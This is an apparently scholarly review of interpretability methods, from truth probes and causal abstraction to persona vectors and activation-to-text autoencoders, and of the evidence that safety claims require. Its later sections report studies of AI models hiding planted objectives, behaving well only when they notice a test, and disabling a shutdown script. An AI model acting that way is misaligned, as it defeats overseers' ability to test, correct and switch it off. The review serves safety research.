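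A probe can pass an ordinary test almost perfectly without detecting truth. In Llama-3.1-8B, probes trained on sentences like "The city of Paris is in France" were nearly perfect from layer 4 onwards. But between layers 4 and 10 the same probes scored about 0 on negated sentences, such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia", as we would expect if they detected whether the city and the country belonged together and ignored the word "not". By the middle layers, probes trained on the plain sentences worked well on the negated ones too.

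For harder statements, which required the model to count how many of five cities were in Germany or check a sum with several steps, probes could detect whether a statement was true only in later layers, and they generalised much less well. Telling the model to judge whether the statement was correct also changed the truth direction, although it could help probes generalise to simple facts.

Earlier results were mixed on whether a probe trained on one task works on another. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) reports that probes trained on different tasks have little in common and transfer badly. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) reports that probes trained on simple facts generally did better on exam questions than probes trained on the exam questions themselves.

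In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues offer a way to reconcile such findings. They trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B, each using one of five kinds of statement: definitions, empirical facts, logical inferences, facts about fiction and ethical judgements. Each probe scored above 0.95 on its own kind and did well on the others. But the probes scored only about 0.55 at detecting sycophantic lies. They also failed when a prompt told the model to pretend to be dishonest, so that a true statement counted as the lie.

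A probe trained on all the data did well on everything. So there is a general direction, though training on one kind of statement doesn't find it, and there are more specialised directions too. To test whether a model uses these directions, Ying and colleagues added them to the activations of a smaller Llama model as it compared right and wrong answers to 1,024 factual questions. The specialised directions raised the log of the ratio between the two answers' probabilities by 0.05 on average, which makes the ratio about 5% larger. The general direction lowered the log ratio by 0.07. This wasn't an ideal test of the general direction, which was partly about sycophancy, because the questions were all factual. But there is little sign so far that the model relies on the direction that best reveals truth across different subjects.

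The sycophancy result is hard to interpret because it depends on how Ying and colleagues decided what the model believed. They asked it science and mathematics questions without any opinion attached and took its answers as its beliefs. Then they asked again as a user who claimed expertise, such as a PhD in mathematics, and stated an answer. If the model switched to that answer, they counted it as lying. But the model may have changed its mind because of the user's claimed expertise. Shapira and colleagues found that apparently credible sources sway models a good deal. Some of the "lies" may therefore have been honest mistakes, in which case a truth probe was right not to flag them. A probe trained on these cases might detect that the model had switched answers, whether or not it still believed its first answer.

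### Starting from behaviour

Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, think such difficulties are general. Researchers usually list what a belief does, look for an internal state that does those things, and call it a belief. On one such list, beliefs are mostly accurate, fit together, occur across many subjects and guide what the system does.

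Friedman and Duede object that a state could do all this without being a belief. A barrister who assumes for a trial that her client is innocent will reason and act on that assumption, whatever she privately thinks. Philosophers call this acceptance. It varies with what is at stake, whereas a belief should respond to evidence and stay the same across contexts. Telling them apart requires varying the stakes and the evidence to see what changes, and training a probe on labelled sentences about cities doesn't do that.

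They recommend starting with what models do in varied, realistic settings, and changing the prompts, the tools and the earlier conversation. One example they want to follow is research on weakly electric fish, which sense objects through distortions in an electric field. Researchers had been applying signals to the whole fish. They then watched fish hunt and realised that prey produce signals that affect a much smaller area of the fish. When they applied signals like these, they discovered a filtering mechanism they would otherwise have missed.

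For language models, they cite an experiment by Geng and colleagues that did not examine the models' internals. The researchers asked models for their views on questions such as whether to ban single-use plastics, then had them choose between disposable and reusable utensils. After the models debated or read about the topic, both their stated views and their choices shifted.

This is a good argument against reading beliefs off a probe trained on one dataset. It isn't an argument against studying a model's internals in general, because a researcher can vary the stakes and record activations at the same time. If a well-tested probe gave the same reading while the model's statements changed with the stakes, that would be some evidence that the model was accepting things it didn't believe. Friedman and Duede allow that work on internals may produce important results, and deny only that it is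 the whole story or the largest part of it. They also say the plastics result can be stated without mentioning beliefs. An interpretationist would go further and say that a large enough change in what a model says and does is a change in what it believes.

### Representations without settled goals

Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, take a middle position. They think there is strong evidence that language models represent the world, but they also think nobody yet knows whether models act stably enough to have beliefs and desires.

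To support the first claim, they take conditions from rival theories of representation and argue that language models meet all of them. The conditions are that the states carry information, cause behaviour, support sensible reasoning, have a structure that mirrors what they represent, and result from a selection process such as training.

Some of the evidence that models represent the world internally comes from Othello-GPT, a model trained on sequences of Othello moves. Probes of its internal activity read the contents of each square with an error rate of 1.7%. Editing the pattern that represented the board changed the model's predictions, which wouldn't be explained by a probe computing the board from a record of the moves. The model also did equally well on games that began with an opening move left out of its training. GPT-3, which had learned only from text, provides evidence that models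 can capture relations between colours. After seeing a few examples that matched shades of red to numerical colour codes, it could work out codes for blues.

The evidence about action is more mixed. Coding agents make plans, test their work and change course when something fails, behavior that is easy to describe in terms of beliefs and goals. But users set those goals, and agents often start each session with no memory of the last. Small changes in a prompt's wording can also make a model behave quite differently, which Goldstein and Levinstein consider potentially the most serious threat to the idea that it has beliefs and desires.

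They expect representationalists to settle the matter more easily, because researchers have perfect access to a model's internals and much less behavioural evidence than they have for humans. This seems optimistic, because researchers can read every number in a network and still disagree about how to divide it into parts. Behavioural evidence is also less scarce than it was, now that researchers such as Zhao and colleagues can draw on huge collections of agents' records.

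### Are bananas yellow?

One reported finding seems to cast doubt on whether a model has beliefs at all. The Decoder's *AI models don't have a unified "self"* reports that Anthropic found that Claude uses one mechanism to know that bananas are yellow and another, unconnected one to confirm that "Bananas are yellow" is true. It quotes Josh Batson, a researcher at the company, who compared a model to a book in which pizza is the best food on one page and pasta is the best on another, and nobody would ask what such a book really thinks.

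In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (2025), Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, including Batson, asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to answer yes or no to whether the colour of a banana is yellow. It answered yes, and when they changed "yellow" to "red", it answered no. They had expected the model to recall a banana's colour and compare it with the one in the question, but they found no clear evidence that it did.

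Their method fills a gap in earlier attribution graphs, which couldn't explain why an attention head attended to one word and not another. The score that decides how much a head attends from one token to another has the form

score = x₁ᵀWx₂

where x₁ and x₂ are the activations at the two tokens and W is a grid of the head's weights. If each x is a sum of features, the score splits into a separate contribution from each pair of features. In one group of heads, which Kamath and colleagues call concordance heads, pairing "banana" with "yellow" raised the score and pairing it with "red" lowered it. In another group, the discordance heads, the effects were reversed. When the researchers weakened a "yellow" feature and strengthened a "red" one in the input to these heads, the model's answer flipped from yes to no.

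The same heads seemed to check whether 18 + 5 = 23, again without clear evidence that the model worked out the sum first. Similarly, people can tell without multiplying that 24 × 4 isn't 1,023,331.

Kamath and colleagues take this to support the view that models have distinct mechanisms for checking answers and for computing them. But their banana experiment traced only yes-or-no answers, not how the model produces "yellow" when asked what colour bananas are. It therefore doesn't establish The Decoder's claim that the two mechanisms are unconnected. The checking heads work on features for bananas and for yellow, and recalling the colour could well involve the same features.

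A representationalist can accept separate mechanisms for answering and checking if both use the same stored information, because one state then plays both roles. If the model stores the information separately for each, neither copy does everything a belief is supposed to do. For an interpretationist, the number of mechanisms doesn't matter as long as the answers agree. When the answers disagree, Chalmers suggests using the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel's idea of "in-between believing", which applies to people who have no definite belief on a question but lean one way or another depending on the context.

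Someone could edit the checking heads so that the model denies that bananas are yellow, and then ask it what colour they are. If it still answered "yellow", both camps would have a reason to stop talking about a single belief, at least in the edited model. An interpretationist could learn this from the model's answers, but knowing which heads to edit would require looking inside the model.

The results from truth probes also affect the two camps differently. For a representationalist, they count against the idea that a model marks all its beliefs in the same way and then acts on that mark. But believing that Paris is in France requires a state that represents that fact, and may not require a general mark for truth, so the evidence from Othello-GPT still stands. An interpretationist can treat a probe as an instrument that must be calibrated against behaviour. Ying and colleagues did roughly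 this when they took a model's answer to a plain question as its belief.

### The next conversation

Suppose an interpreter has correctly predicted a model's behaviour in a thousand conversations by assuming that the model wants to help its users. In the next conversation, the model has access to a company's bank account. A critic can object that the thousand successes give no reason to expect another, because a model that only wanted to seem helpful during testing would have behaved in the same way. Friedman and Duede concede part of this, saying that behaviour in one context won't necessarily hold in another, and they regard the resulting slow progress as appropriate caution. A representationalist will add that finding the state that produced the helpful behaviour, and checking that it is still operating, would give a reason to expect the next prediction to succeed.

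An interpretationist can reply that attributing a desire does more than summarise past behaviour. On the philosopher Robert Stalnaker's definition, wanting something means being disposed to act in ways that would bring it about if one's beliefs were true, so the attribution also covers situations nobody has tried yet. This means it could turn out to be false. If the model empties the account, the interpretationist will conclude that it never simply wanted to help. An attribution that has passed many varied tests, including some designed to refute it, deserves more confidence than one that has passed the same easy test a thousand times.

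Looking inside the model doesn't avoid the problem either, because someone who has found the mechanism behind one kind of behaviour still has to show that it will operate in new situations. The early-layer probes, for example, were nearly perfect on sentences about cities until the sentences contained the word "not".

This is a good reply to the claim that past success gives no reason at all, since that claim would undermine almost any prediction. The reply is weaker for models whose behaviour changes from one conversation to the next. Goldstein and Levinstein suggest two ways for interpretationists to deal with such models. One is to treat each conversation as a new agent with its own beliefs and desires. That may be accurate, but then knowing what one agent wanted is little help in predicting what the next will want, which is close to what the critic claimed.

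They could instead say that the model has one stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and says different things because it is willing to lie. This gives some basis for predicting the next conversation, but a goal this vague can fit almost any reply after the fact unless someone says in advance which replies it rules out.

Interpretationists can also use evidence from inside a model, just as a brain scan could support Sternberg's explanation without becoming part of it. They could study a model's activations to learn how it is disposed to act and still hold that its beliefs and desires consist in those dispositions.

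## Can whole-model terms be tied to the internals without a full decomposition?

Interpretationists and representationalists would both benefit from a way to tie a single term, such as "sycophantic" or "believes that p", to something inside a model without explaining the rest. Shapiro distinguishes two kinds of naturalism, one about what a thing is made of and the other about whether good science needs it. Hochstein argues that nobody can apply either standard without relying on the other, which would mean that the model's internals and the term's success can't be assessed separately.

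### Maps in a rat's brain

An ontological naturalist who wants to explain how physical things can represent must start with examples of things that do. Biologists describe neurons, viruses and plants in representational terms, and the philosopher Carrie Figdor argues that they mean it literally. John Searle insists that only living things really represent. Someone who agrees with Searle will look for a theory in which biology matters, while someone who thinks computers can represent will look for a different one. Hochstein sees no principled way to choose the examples except by asking which uses of the term belong to successful theories, which is Shapiro's test. He doesn't think introspection helps, because a person looking at a tree notices a tree, and may notice an experience "about" a tree only after being taught to describe it that way.

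Scientists often judge a theory by whether it lets them intervene successfully, but what they think they have changed depends on what they already accept as real. In 1948 the psychologist Edward Tolman used "cognitive maps" to explain how rats find their way through mazes. On the reading Hochstein follows, the map was a metaphor for causes inside the animal that simple stimulus-response links left out. Tolman was broadly a behaviourist, and his theory did not include pictures in the head. From the 1970s John O'Keefe and his colleagues studied place cells, neurons that fire when a rat is in a particular location, and concluded that the brain contains a map in a much more literal sense.

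Hochstein argues that O'Keefe's experiments fit Tolman's interpretation, but fit two others equally well. Egan holds that talk of representation is a gloss on the mechanism, and Segundo-Ortin and Hutto propose that place cells firing ahead of a movement are simply part of the movement. Each camp can count the same experiments as a success. So an ontological naturalist can't use the theory's success to determine whether there are maps in the brain, because the answer depends on what the scientists assumed when they began.

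This circle often isn't vicious, because the starting assumption often doesn't guarantee the result. Researchers who believed that place cells encode locations changed the rats' surroundings to find out which changes altered the firing. They could have found that the firing had nothing to do with location, which would have counted against their assumption. Hochstein allows that experiments can decide between two interpretations that predict different results. He thinks these interpretations don't predict different results, but that seems hasty for at least one of them. A rat that is planning might consider a route and reject it. If place cells fired in the order of a route that the rat never took, it would be hard to call the firing part of taking that route.

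Egan's view is harder to test because she accepts the same physical states with the same effects and disagrees only about whether their content is real. Hochstein's circle does seem inescapable here, but the remaining disagreement is narrow. Egan could accept the editing experiment on Othello-GPT, and an engineer can find out whether the board pattern affects the network's moves without settling whether it "really" represents a board.

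### Intervening at two levels

Researchers need to say in advance what would count as a match between a description of the whole model and its internal activity, or they risk finding whatever they assumed. Causal abstraction, the idea behind Méloux and colleagues' test of the exclusive-or network, is a formal way to do this. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) proposes it as a common language for interpretability and compares studying a large network to studying the weather or an economy, where many small variables interact. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, use it to say when a physical system carries out a particular computation.

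The definition needs two causal models. Each is a set of variables with a rule for how every variable depends on others. In the detailed model, L, the variables might be a network's activations. The simple model, H, has fewer variables, such as the steps of an algorithm. A map τ translates the values in L into values in H, and a second map ω translates interventions on L into interventions on H. Write Run(Lᵢ) for the values that L takes after an intervention i. Then H is an abstraction of L if, for every intervention that the maps cover,

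τ(Run(Lᵢ)) = Run(H_ω(ᵢ)).

The two sides have to agree. On the left, we intervene on the detailed model, run it and then translate the result. On the right, we translate the intervention first and then run the simple model.

Suppose the simple model adds three numbers by way of an intermediate sum:

S = a + b

O = S + c

The detailed model stores the tens of a + b in one cell, T, and the units in another, U, and outputs y = 10T + U + c. The map sets S = 10T + U and O = y. For the inputs 7, 8 and 4, T is 1, U is 5 and the output is 19. For 20, 3 and 9, T is 2, U is 3 and the output is 32.

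Suppose we run the first sum again, but copy in T and U from the second. The detailed model gives 20 + 3 + 4 = 27. If we instead translate the copied cells into the simple model, S becomes 23, and the simple model gives 23 + 4 = 27. The results agree, as they would for any pair of sums. If T and U had been a record that the rest of the machine never used, copying them would have left the output at 19, and the test would have failed.

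Chen and colleagues used patching, which copies values from another run in this way, on the hydrogen question. Causal abstraction also requires the result to match a particular algorithm's prediction, which is a stricter test than whether the patch changes the answer.

Tying a whole-model term to the internals can take much less than a full decomposition. In the stricter version of the definition, called constructive abstraction, each variable in the simple model gets its own group of cells in the detailed one, and any number of cells can be left over. The same test could be applied to a theory of when chatbots give in to users, although none of these papers does so. One variable in the simple model might record whether the chatbot can solve the puzzle by itself. Researchers would look for a matching pattern of activations, copy it from a puzzle the chatbot can solve into a run on one it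 can't, and check whether the chatbot stops giving in. If it did, a term from the whole-model theory would have a counterpart inside the network, even if nobody understood the rest of the network.

### When the map does the work

The weak point is the map. Another adding machine could compute t = a + b + c in one step, output t, and keep a copy of c in a cell, w, that nothing else uses. This machine never computes a + b, but t − w always equals a + b, so someone could define S as t − w. For 7, 8 and 4, t is 19 and w is 4. To change S to 23 while leaving w alone, they would have to set t to 27, and the output would be 27, as the simple model predicts. The machine would pass the test even though it skips the step the test was supposed to detect.

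*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that an exact match between two models doesn't show where in the detailed model each variable of the simple one is. Geiger and colleagues describe a logic circuit that illustrates this. It computes its answer from four inputs at once, yet relabelling its variables turns it exactly into a circuit that works in two stages.

One remedy would be to allow only swaps of whole cells. Copying both t and w from the second sum into the first gives 32, not 27, so the machine would fail. But single neurons in a real network often have no clear role, so researchers usually allow the map to mix neurons. They then have to decide how much mixing to allow.

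Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that with no limit on the map, any algorithm for a task can be matched to any network that performs it. They considered interventions that use values the model would produce on some input, as patching does, and made five assumptions:

1. The possible inputs can be listed one after another, as all finite strings of text can.
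2. Different inputs always produce different activations in every layer.
3. In every layer, some setting of the activations would produce each possible output.
4. The network has enough neurons, in the right order, to match the algorithm's steps.
5. The network performs the task correctly.

The second and third assumptions explain most of the result. If different inputs always produce different activations, the activations contain enough information to recover the whole input. A sufficiently complicated map can use that information to compute what the algorithm would do and then select activations that produce the required answer, so the map itself does the algorithm's computation. Sutter and colleagues showed that the second assumption almost certainly holds for a transformer with random weights, if the weights can be any real numbers. The third can fail in theory, though language models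 do seem able to produce all their possible outputs.

Philosophers faced a similar problem when they tried to say what it takes for a physical object to run a program. If any mapping between the object's states and the program's steps is enough, even a rock can count as running a program. Geiger and colleagues note that such triviality arguments convinced many philosophers to look for stricter criteria.

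Sutter and colleagues also tried to train maps, because a map can exist without anyone being able to find it. They used Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million weights, and sentences like the one about John and Mary that GPT-2 Small completed. The proposed algorithm first records whether the giver was named first or second, then outputs the other name. Using a trained map, they measured how often swapping the recorded value changed the model's answer as the algorithm predicted.

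A flexible, non-linear map could match the algorithm even to the two smallest models, which had never learned the task. The match was perfect on models with random weights, which had not learned the algorithm or anything else. These results go beyond the theorem, which assumes that the network can perform the task.

A second experiment used a small network that determined whether the items matched in both of two input pairs or in neither. With linear maps, which could only rotate or reflect the space of activations, the intermediate steps were much harder to find in the third layer than in earlier ones. That difference disappeared with non-linear maps, so these maps also obscured where the network handled those steps.

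### Which maps to allow

Sutter and colleagues suggest restricting the map to linear functions if there is reason to think that a network stores the relevant information along straight directions. In the largest Pythia model, linear maps came close to a perfect match only after training, roughly when the model learned the task. However, they sometimes scored higher than the model on the task, so even a linear map may supply some of the answer itself. The alternative is to balance the map's accuracy against its complexity, but nobody has a principled way to weight the two.

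New cases are a better test of a map. When Sutter and colleagues trained a map on sentences with one set of names and tested it on sentences with another, it failed. If the map had found how the network keeps track of givers, it should have worked whatever their names were. Geiger and colleagues also think the question of which maps to allow is best explored in connection with generalisation and prediction. Explanations of the internals would then have to meet the same standard as theories of whole models, which is to predict cases they weren't built from.

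Linear maps have since turned out to be less reliable than they seemed. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) imagine a language model that correctly uses "is" for singular subjects and "are" for plural ones. They add one neuron that records whether the subject is male or female and has no effect on anything. A linear map can then make the model appear to follow the absurd rule that men take "is" and women take "are".

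A simplified example with numbers shows how. Let n be −1 for a singular subject and +1 for a plural one, and let g be −1 for a man and +1 for a woman. The feature z = n + g is then −2 for "the man" and 0 for "the woman". If we copy z = 0 into the sentence about the man and leave g at −1, n becomes +1 and the model writes "are". The swap has used a difference in gender to change n, which controls the verb, although gender has no effect on n when the model runs normally.

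Sutter and colleagues call this a parasite feature. They used linear maps only slightly more flexible than rotations to find such features in pretrained models, on grammatical agreement and two-digit addition tasks. They conclude that matching an algorithm under intervention is necessary but not sufficient for a faithful explanation. A sensible control would be to search for a rule that the network is known not to follow, such as the one about men and women. If that search succeeds, finding the expected rule with the same method is weak evidence that the network follows it.

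A match that holds up on new cases and under controls of this kind reveals part of a mechanism, because it identifies an intermediate step and what the network does with it. A parasite feature can be used to change the verb, but it doesn't explain why the network produced that verb.

### A direction for a trait

Causal abstraction tests whether a model implements a proposed algorithm, and nobody has a good algorithm to propose for a trait such as sycophancy. Researchers can instead extract a persona vector, which is a direction in the model's activations associated with the trait. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes how to do this automatically, using only a few words of ordinary language to describe the trait.

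*PERSONA* (2026) lays out a procedure. Given the description, a language model writes pairs of instructions, one encouraging the trait and one discouraging it, together with test questions and a rubric for scoring the replies. The model under study answers the questions under both kinds of instruction, while researchers record its activations. The persona vector is the difference between the averages:

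v = (mean activation with the trait) − (mean activation without it)

Both sets of replies answer similar questions, so subtracting should cancel much of what they share, such as the topic. Researchers can measure how strongly the trait is present in a new activation h by how far h lies along v. To steer the model, they replace h with h + αv, where a positive α strengthens the trait and a negative one weakens it.

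The vectors could have depended arbitrarily on who wrote the instructions, much as a sparse autoencoder's dictionary depends on its random seed. *PERSONA* reports that vectors for a Llama model worked well with instructions from several language models, including small ones. The method is therefore fairly robust as a tool, though the vectors may still point in different directions.

Researchers who steer a model also need to check that its replies still make sense, because steering hard enough in any direction can turn them into nonsense. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) follows the vectors through the training of an open model with 7 billion weights. For each trait, the researchers combined 20 prompts with five wordings of the instruction. They steered the model with the resulting vector, at a strength chosen to keep its replies coherent, and had another model score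 the replies for the trait and for coherence. They measured the effect as the trait score with steering minus the score without it.

Training a model on the narrow task of writing insecure code can unintentionally make it behave badly in conversations that have nothing to do with code. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. According to *Where is the Mind?* (2026), the training shifts the model along its "evil" direction, and persona vectors predict the personality changes that narrow training produces. Adding the "evil" direction brings on the misbehaviour, and subtracting it suppresses the misbehaviour.

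This avoids Hochstein's circle. The word "evil" determined which instructions the researchers used, and therefore which direction they found, but not what would happen when somebody trained the model on bad code, so the prediction could have failed. The vectors also seem to do better than trait questionnaires, since moving a model along a vector changes what it does and not just how it describes itself. The prediction would be more convincing if the people scoring the behaviour used a different rubric from the one that produced the vector. Otherwise, a rubric under which rudeness counts as evil could produce a vector for rudeness and then appear to confirm that it was a vector for evil.

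*Where is the Mind?* calls persona vectors the "mechanistic basis" of emergent misalignment, and suggests that they act as gateways to many kinds of behaviour already present in the weights. "Mechanistic basis" claims too much if a mechanism has to consist of organised parts. Identifying a persona vector doesn't show which attention heads push the model along it, or how a shift leads to bad medical advice in one conversation and a threat in another. On Woodward's account, the vector can still explain the misbehaviour.

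Subtracting a vector, however, gives better evidence about a model's ordinary behavior than adding it does. If adding a vector makes a model flatter people, its ordinary flattery might still come about in another way. If subtracting the vector stops the ordinary flattery, the direction is probably involved. Researchers would still need to check what else had changed, as Shapira and colleagues did after setting weights to zero. Persona vectors therefore offer a way to change a model's behavior, and apparently a useful way to predict it, but they don't yet show how the model produces it.

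### Turning activations into text

A persona vector can reveal only a trait that somebody thought to look for. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues wanted a method that could turn up things nobody had thought of, and trained two copies of a model to translate its activations into ordinary text and back. The first copy, the verbaliser, receives an activation h in place of a word and writes a description z. The second, the reconstructor, reads only the description and tries to produce the original activation. Training reduces the average of

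‖h − AR(z)‖²,

where AR(z) is the reconstructor's attempt. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) calls this a round trip. Nobody knows the correct description of an activation, but anyone can measure whether the round trip ended near where it started.

The usual score is the fraction of variance explained. It is 1 minus the ratio of the reconstructor's average squared error to the error from always guessing the average activation. If guessing the average gives an error of 1 and the reconstructor gives an error of 0.3, the score is 0.7. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first trained both copies on summaries of text that Claude had written, which gave scores of about 0.3 to 0.4. Further training raised the scores to between 0.6 and 0.8. Some early runs that skipped the summaries produced garbled text even as the score rose.

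A good score therefore doesn't guarantee that a description means what it appears to mean, because the two copies might have developed a private code that hides information in word order or odd phrasing. To test this, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French. The scores fell only a little, so most of the useful information was probably in the descriptions' ordinary meaning.

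False statements are a bigger problem. Given a passage about Korean historical records, the verbaliser named a chronicle that the passage didn't mention. Errors like this stayed about as common throughout training. Descriptions of the general theme were more reliable than specific details, and a statement that recurred at several neighbouring words was more likely to be true. Deleting true statements also damaged the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, though the difference was too noisy to use for checking individual statements. All these checks covered statements about the text, which anyone can verify by reading it, but there is no similar record for verifying statements about what the model was thinking, which are the ones people most want to check.

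Fraser-Taliente and colleagues dealt with this by changing something that should affect the model's thoughts and checking whether the descriptions changed too. They wanted to know whether Claude Opus 4.6 suspected it was being tested when it didn't say so. Steering the model towards that suspicion made descriptions that mentioned a test more common, and making test questions look more like real requests tended to make them less common. According to Anthropic, such descriptions appeared on 26% of problems in a popular coding benchmark and in fewer than 1% of real conversations. The percentages show which situations arouse more suspicion, but they don't measure how strong the suspicion is. On one test, the descriptions revealed suspicion less often than the model's written reasoning did.

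Editing the descriptions can also change what the model writes. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues reused the couplet that Claude 3.5 Haiku had planned to end with "rabbit", and found the same rhyme in the description of Opus 4.6's activations at the end of the first line. They changed the rabbit in the description to a mouse, changed the related words to match, and turned the original and edited descriptions back into activations. When they added the difference between the two to the model's activations, the model ended its line with the new rhyme about half the time.

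That edit might just have made the word "mouse" more likely. In another test, the system prompt offered a reward for even numbers, and the model gave even numbers although the user had asked for an odd one. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description made it give odd numbers more often. Because this edit didn't name the answer, it is better evidence that the description captured something the model used in choosing. But the behaviour was fragile, and the researchers couldn't reproduce it on the public version of the model.

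The method has been a good source of hypotheses. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian, and the descriptions suggested that the model represented the user as a Russian speaker long before it replied. The researchers guessed that the training data contained questions translated into English with the answers left untranslated, and they later found such data. In a test described by Anthropic, an AI auditor had to discover the hidden motive of a model that researchers had trained to misbehave. Without access to the training data, the auditor succeeded 12% to 15% of the time with the descriptions and less than 3% of the time with other tools.

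The descriptions still don't amount to a mechanism. The verbaliser is itself a large neural network that nobody has taken apart, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call it a black box and accept that it might infer things the activation doesn't contain. The reason to trust it is that its descriptions have predicted other findings fairly well, which is the same kind of reason people give for trusting a theory of a whole model.

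The descriptions can still help researchers find a mechanism. In one test, Opus 4.6 had to use a software tool for a sum whose answer was 491. The researchers had rigged the tool to return 492, but the model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had relied on an answer it worked out in advance. An attribution graph then showed that features for a number ending in 91 were already active while the model read the question, and that they outweighed the features for the tool's 92. The graph covered only this one answer, and the researchers knew what to look for in it because they had read the descriptions first.

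## Which kind of explanation does a safety claim need?

A developer who calls a chatbot safe could mean that it usually behaves well, that it will behave well in conditions nobody has tested, or that it has no goal that it conceals from the people testing it. One of these claims can be true while another is false. A model might be helpful in nearly every conversation and still do something disastrous the first time a company connects it to a bank account. A model with a concealed goal might behave perfectly for years because no task gives it a good opportunity to pursue that goal.

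The claims also need different evidence. To show that a model usually behaves well, a developer can watch a representative sample of its work and count the failures. This takes no explanation, just as an insurer can set premiums for teenage drivers without knowing why they crash. A claim about untested conditions needs a reason to think that whatever made the model behave well in the tests will still be present. That reason could come from a known mechanism, or from a theory of the whole model whose predictions have held across many settings. The claim that a model has no hidden aim is the hardest to support, because a model that has one could pass every test by giving the answers of a model that doesn't, much as Block's lookup table could match a person's conversation.

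### Ten thousand clean trials

Suppose a developer runs 10,000 independent trials and sees no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)^10,000. The highest rate that would still produce one 5% of the time is given by

(1 − p)^10,000 = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/10,000) ≈ 0.0003

After 10,000 trials with no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3 in 10,000. At that rate, a billion uses would produce about 300,000 failures. The true rate may be much lower, or even zero, but these trials can't show that it is. To lower the bound to one failure in a billion uses, the developer would need about three billion trials with no failures.

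Whether a failure rate of 3 in 10,000 is low enough depends on the failure. Most people could tolerate 300,000 slightly flattering replies, but not that many leaked medical records.

The trials also have to be independent. If the developer writes 100 prompts and runs each of them 100 times, and the model's answer to a given prompt hardly varies, the 10,000 runs provide little more evidence than 100 independent trials. The bound is then about 3%, a hundred times higher than it would be with 10,000 independent trials.

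### Forecasting the worst prompt

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) got more information from a small test by measuring each prompt's probability of producing a bad reply. Every prompt has some such probability, but one that the model refuses 999 times in 1,000 looks harmless to someone who tries it once. Jones and colleagues then looked at how the highest probability grew as they added prompts.

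Let Q(n) be the probability that only one prompt in n reaches. Their forecasts assume that

−log Q(n) = C × n^(−k),

where C and k are constants estimated from the ten riskiest prompts in the test. Suppose the riskiest prompt in 100 produces a bad reply once in 10,000 tries, and the riskiest in 1,000 does so once in 1,000 tries. In base-10 logarithms, −log Q has fallen from 4 to 3, so it shrinks by a quarter with every tenfold increase in prompts. It should be 2.25 for the riskiest prompt in 10,000 and about 1.69 for the riskiest in 100,000, which means a bad reply about once in 50 tries. The developer can expect trouble from a prompt that nobody has written yet.

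In most of their experiments, Jones and colleagues used prompts that asked Claude models for help making dangerous substances. When they used 900 prompts to forecast risk across 90,000, 86% of the misuse forecasts came within a factor of ten of the true risk. Across all the test sizes they tried, 72% of their forecasts for the single riskiest prompt were that close. These forecasts underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method. They also forecast how likely a model was to choose options such as avoiding its own shutdown in multiple-choice questions, and those forecasts were off by 5 percentage points on average. The average error was 14 points when no prompt in the test had made the bad option the more likely choice.

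A factor of ten is a wide margin, since a forecast of 2% would count as accurate if the truth were 0.2% or 20%. Still, this theory of the whole model predicts failures before anyone has seen them, without referring to any of the model's parts. It goes further than the simple bound, though the researchers checked it only up to a thousandfold increase in prompts. It also assumes that the prompts people send later come from the same distribution as the test prompts, and Jones and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study what happens when this assumption fails.

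### When use differs from the test

The bound of 3 in 10,000 applies only to the mix of situations that the trials sampled. Suppose 100 of the 10,000 trials gave the model access to a company's files, and the rest were ordinary questions. With no failures in those 100 trials, the bound for work with files is about 3%. If businesses then adopt the model and half of its billion uses involve files, the trial results are compatible with about 15 million failures. If no trial involved files, there is no bound for that work, and the model could fail every time.

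A test can itself be an unusual situation. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, by Google DeepMind's interpretability team, reports that the rate of misaligned behaviour had dropped to 0% when Anthropic ran its alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5. However, the model had become much better at noticing that it was in a test, and it chose the most ethical action in order to pass. Nanda (2025) reports in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that Anthropic's researchers subtracted the difference in activations between prompts about being in a test and prompts about talking to a real user, after which the model misbehaved about 8% of the time.

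That 8% shows that the 0% couldn't be trusted, but it isn't the rate in ordinary use either, because the tests present unusual temptations and the subtraction only partly removed the model's suspicion. The researchers had to look inside the model to show that the 0% was unreliable, but they needed only one direction in its activations and didn't have to know which parts produced it.

Sometimes we can support a prediction about new conditions without examining the model's internals. The DeepMind team gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a series of maths problems and told it that it would shut down before it had finished them. Sometimes the model disabled the shutdown script, even after a request to allow the shutdown. The researchers read its written reasoning and concluded that what looked like a drive for self-preservation was confusion, because the model couldn't both finish the problems and let itself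 be switched off. When they added that shutdown took absolute priority, it always complied. Their explanation, that the model resists when its instructions conflict, is a claim about the whole model, and we can use it to predict how the model would respond to other wordings. Someone who worried that the model was only pretending to be confused would want more evidence, though.

### Hunting for a planted aim

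Researchers have no list of real models with hidden aims on which to test detection methods, so they train models to have them. In an auditing game, one team trains a model to have a secret aim or habit, and another team tries to find it. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit flaws in the system that rewarded its answers, and to conceal this objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of four teams of human auditors found the objective.

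Human auditors can't repeat a game once they know the answer, so Sheshadri and colleagues used an AI auditor, Claude Haiku 4.5. They trained 56 versions of the open model Llama 3.3 70B to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as agreeing with users who are wrong or subtly promoting itself, and not to confess it. The auditor investigated each model, then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour, and succeeded if any of them was right.

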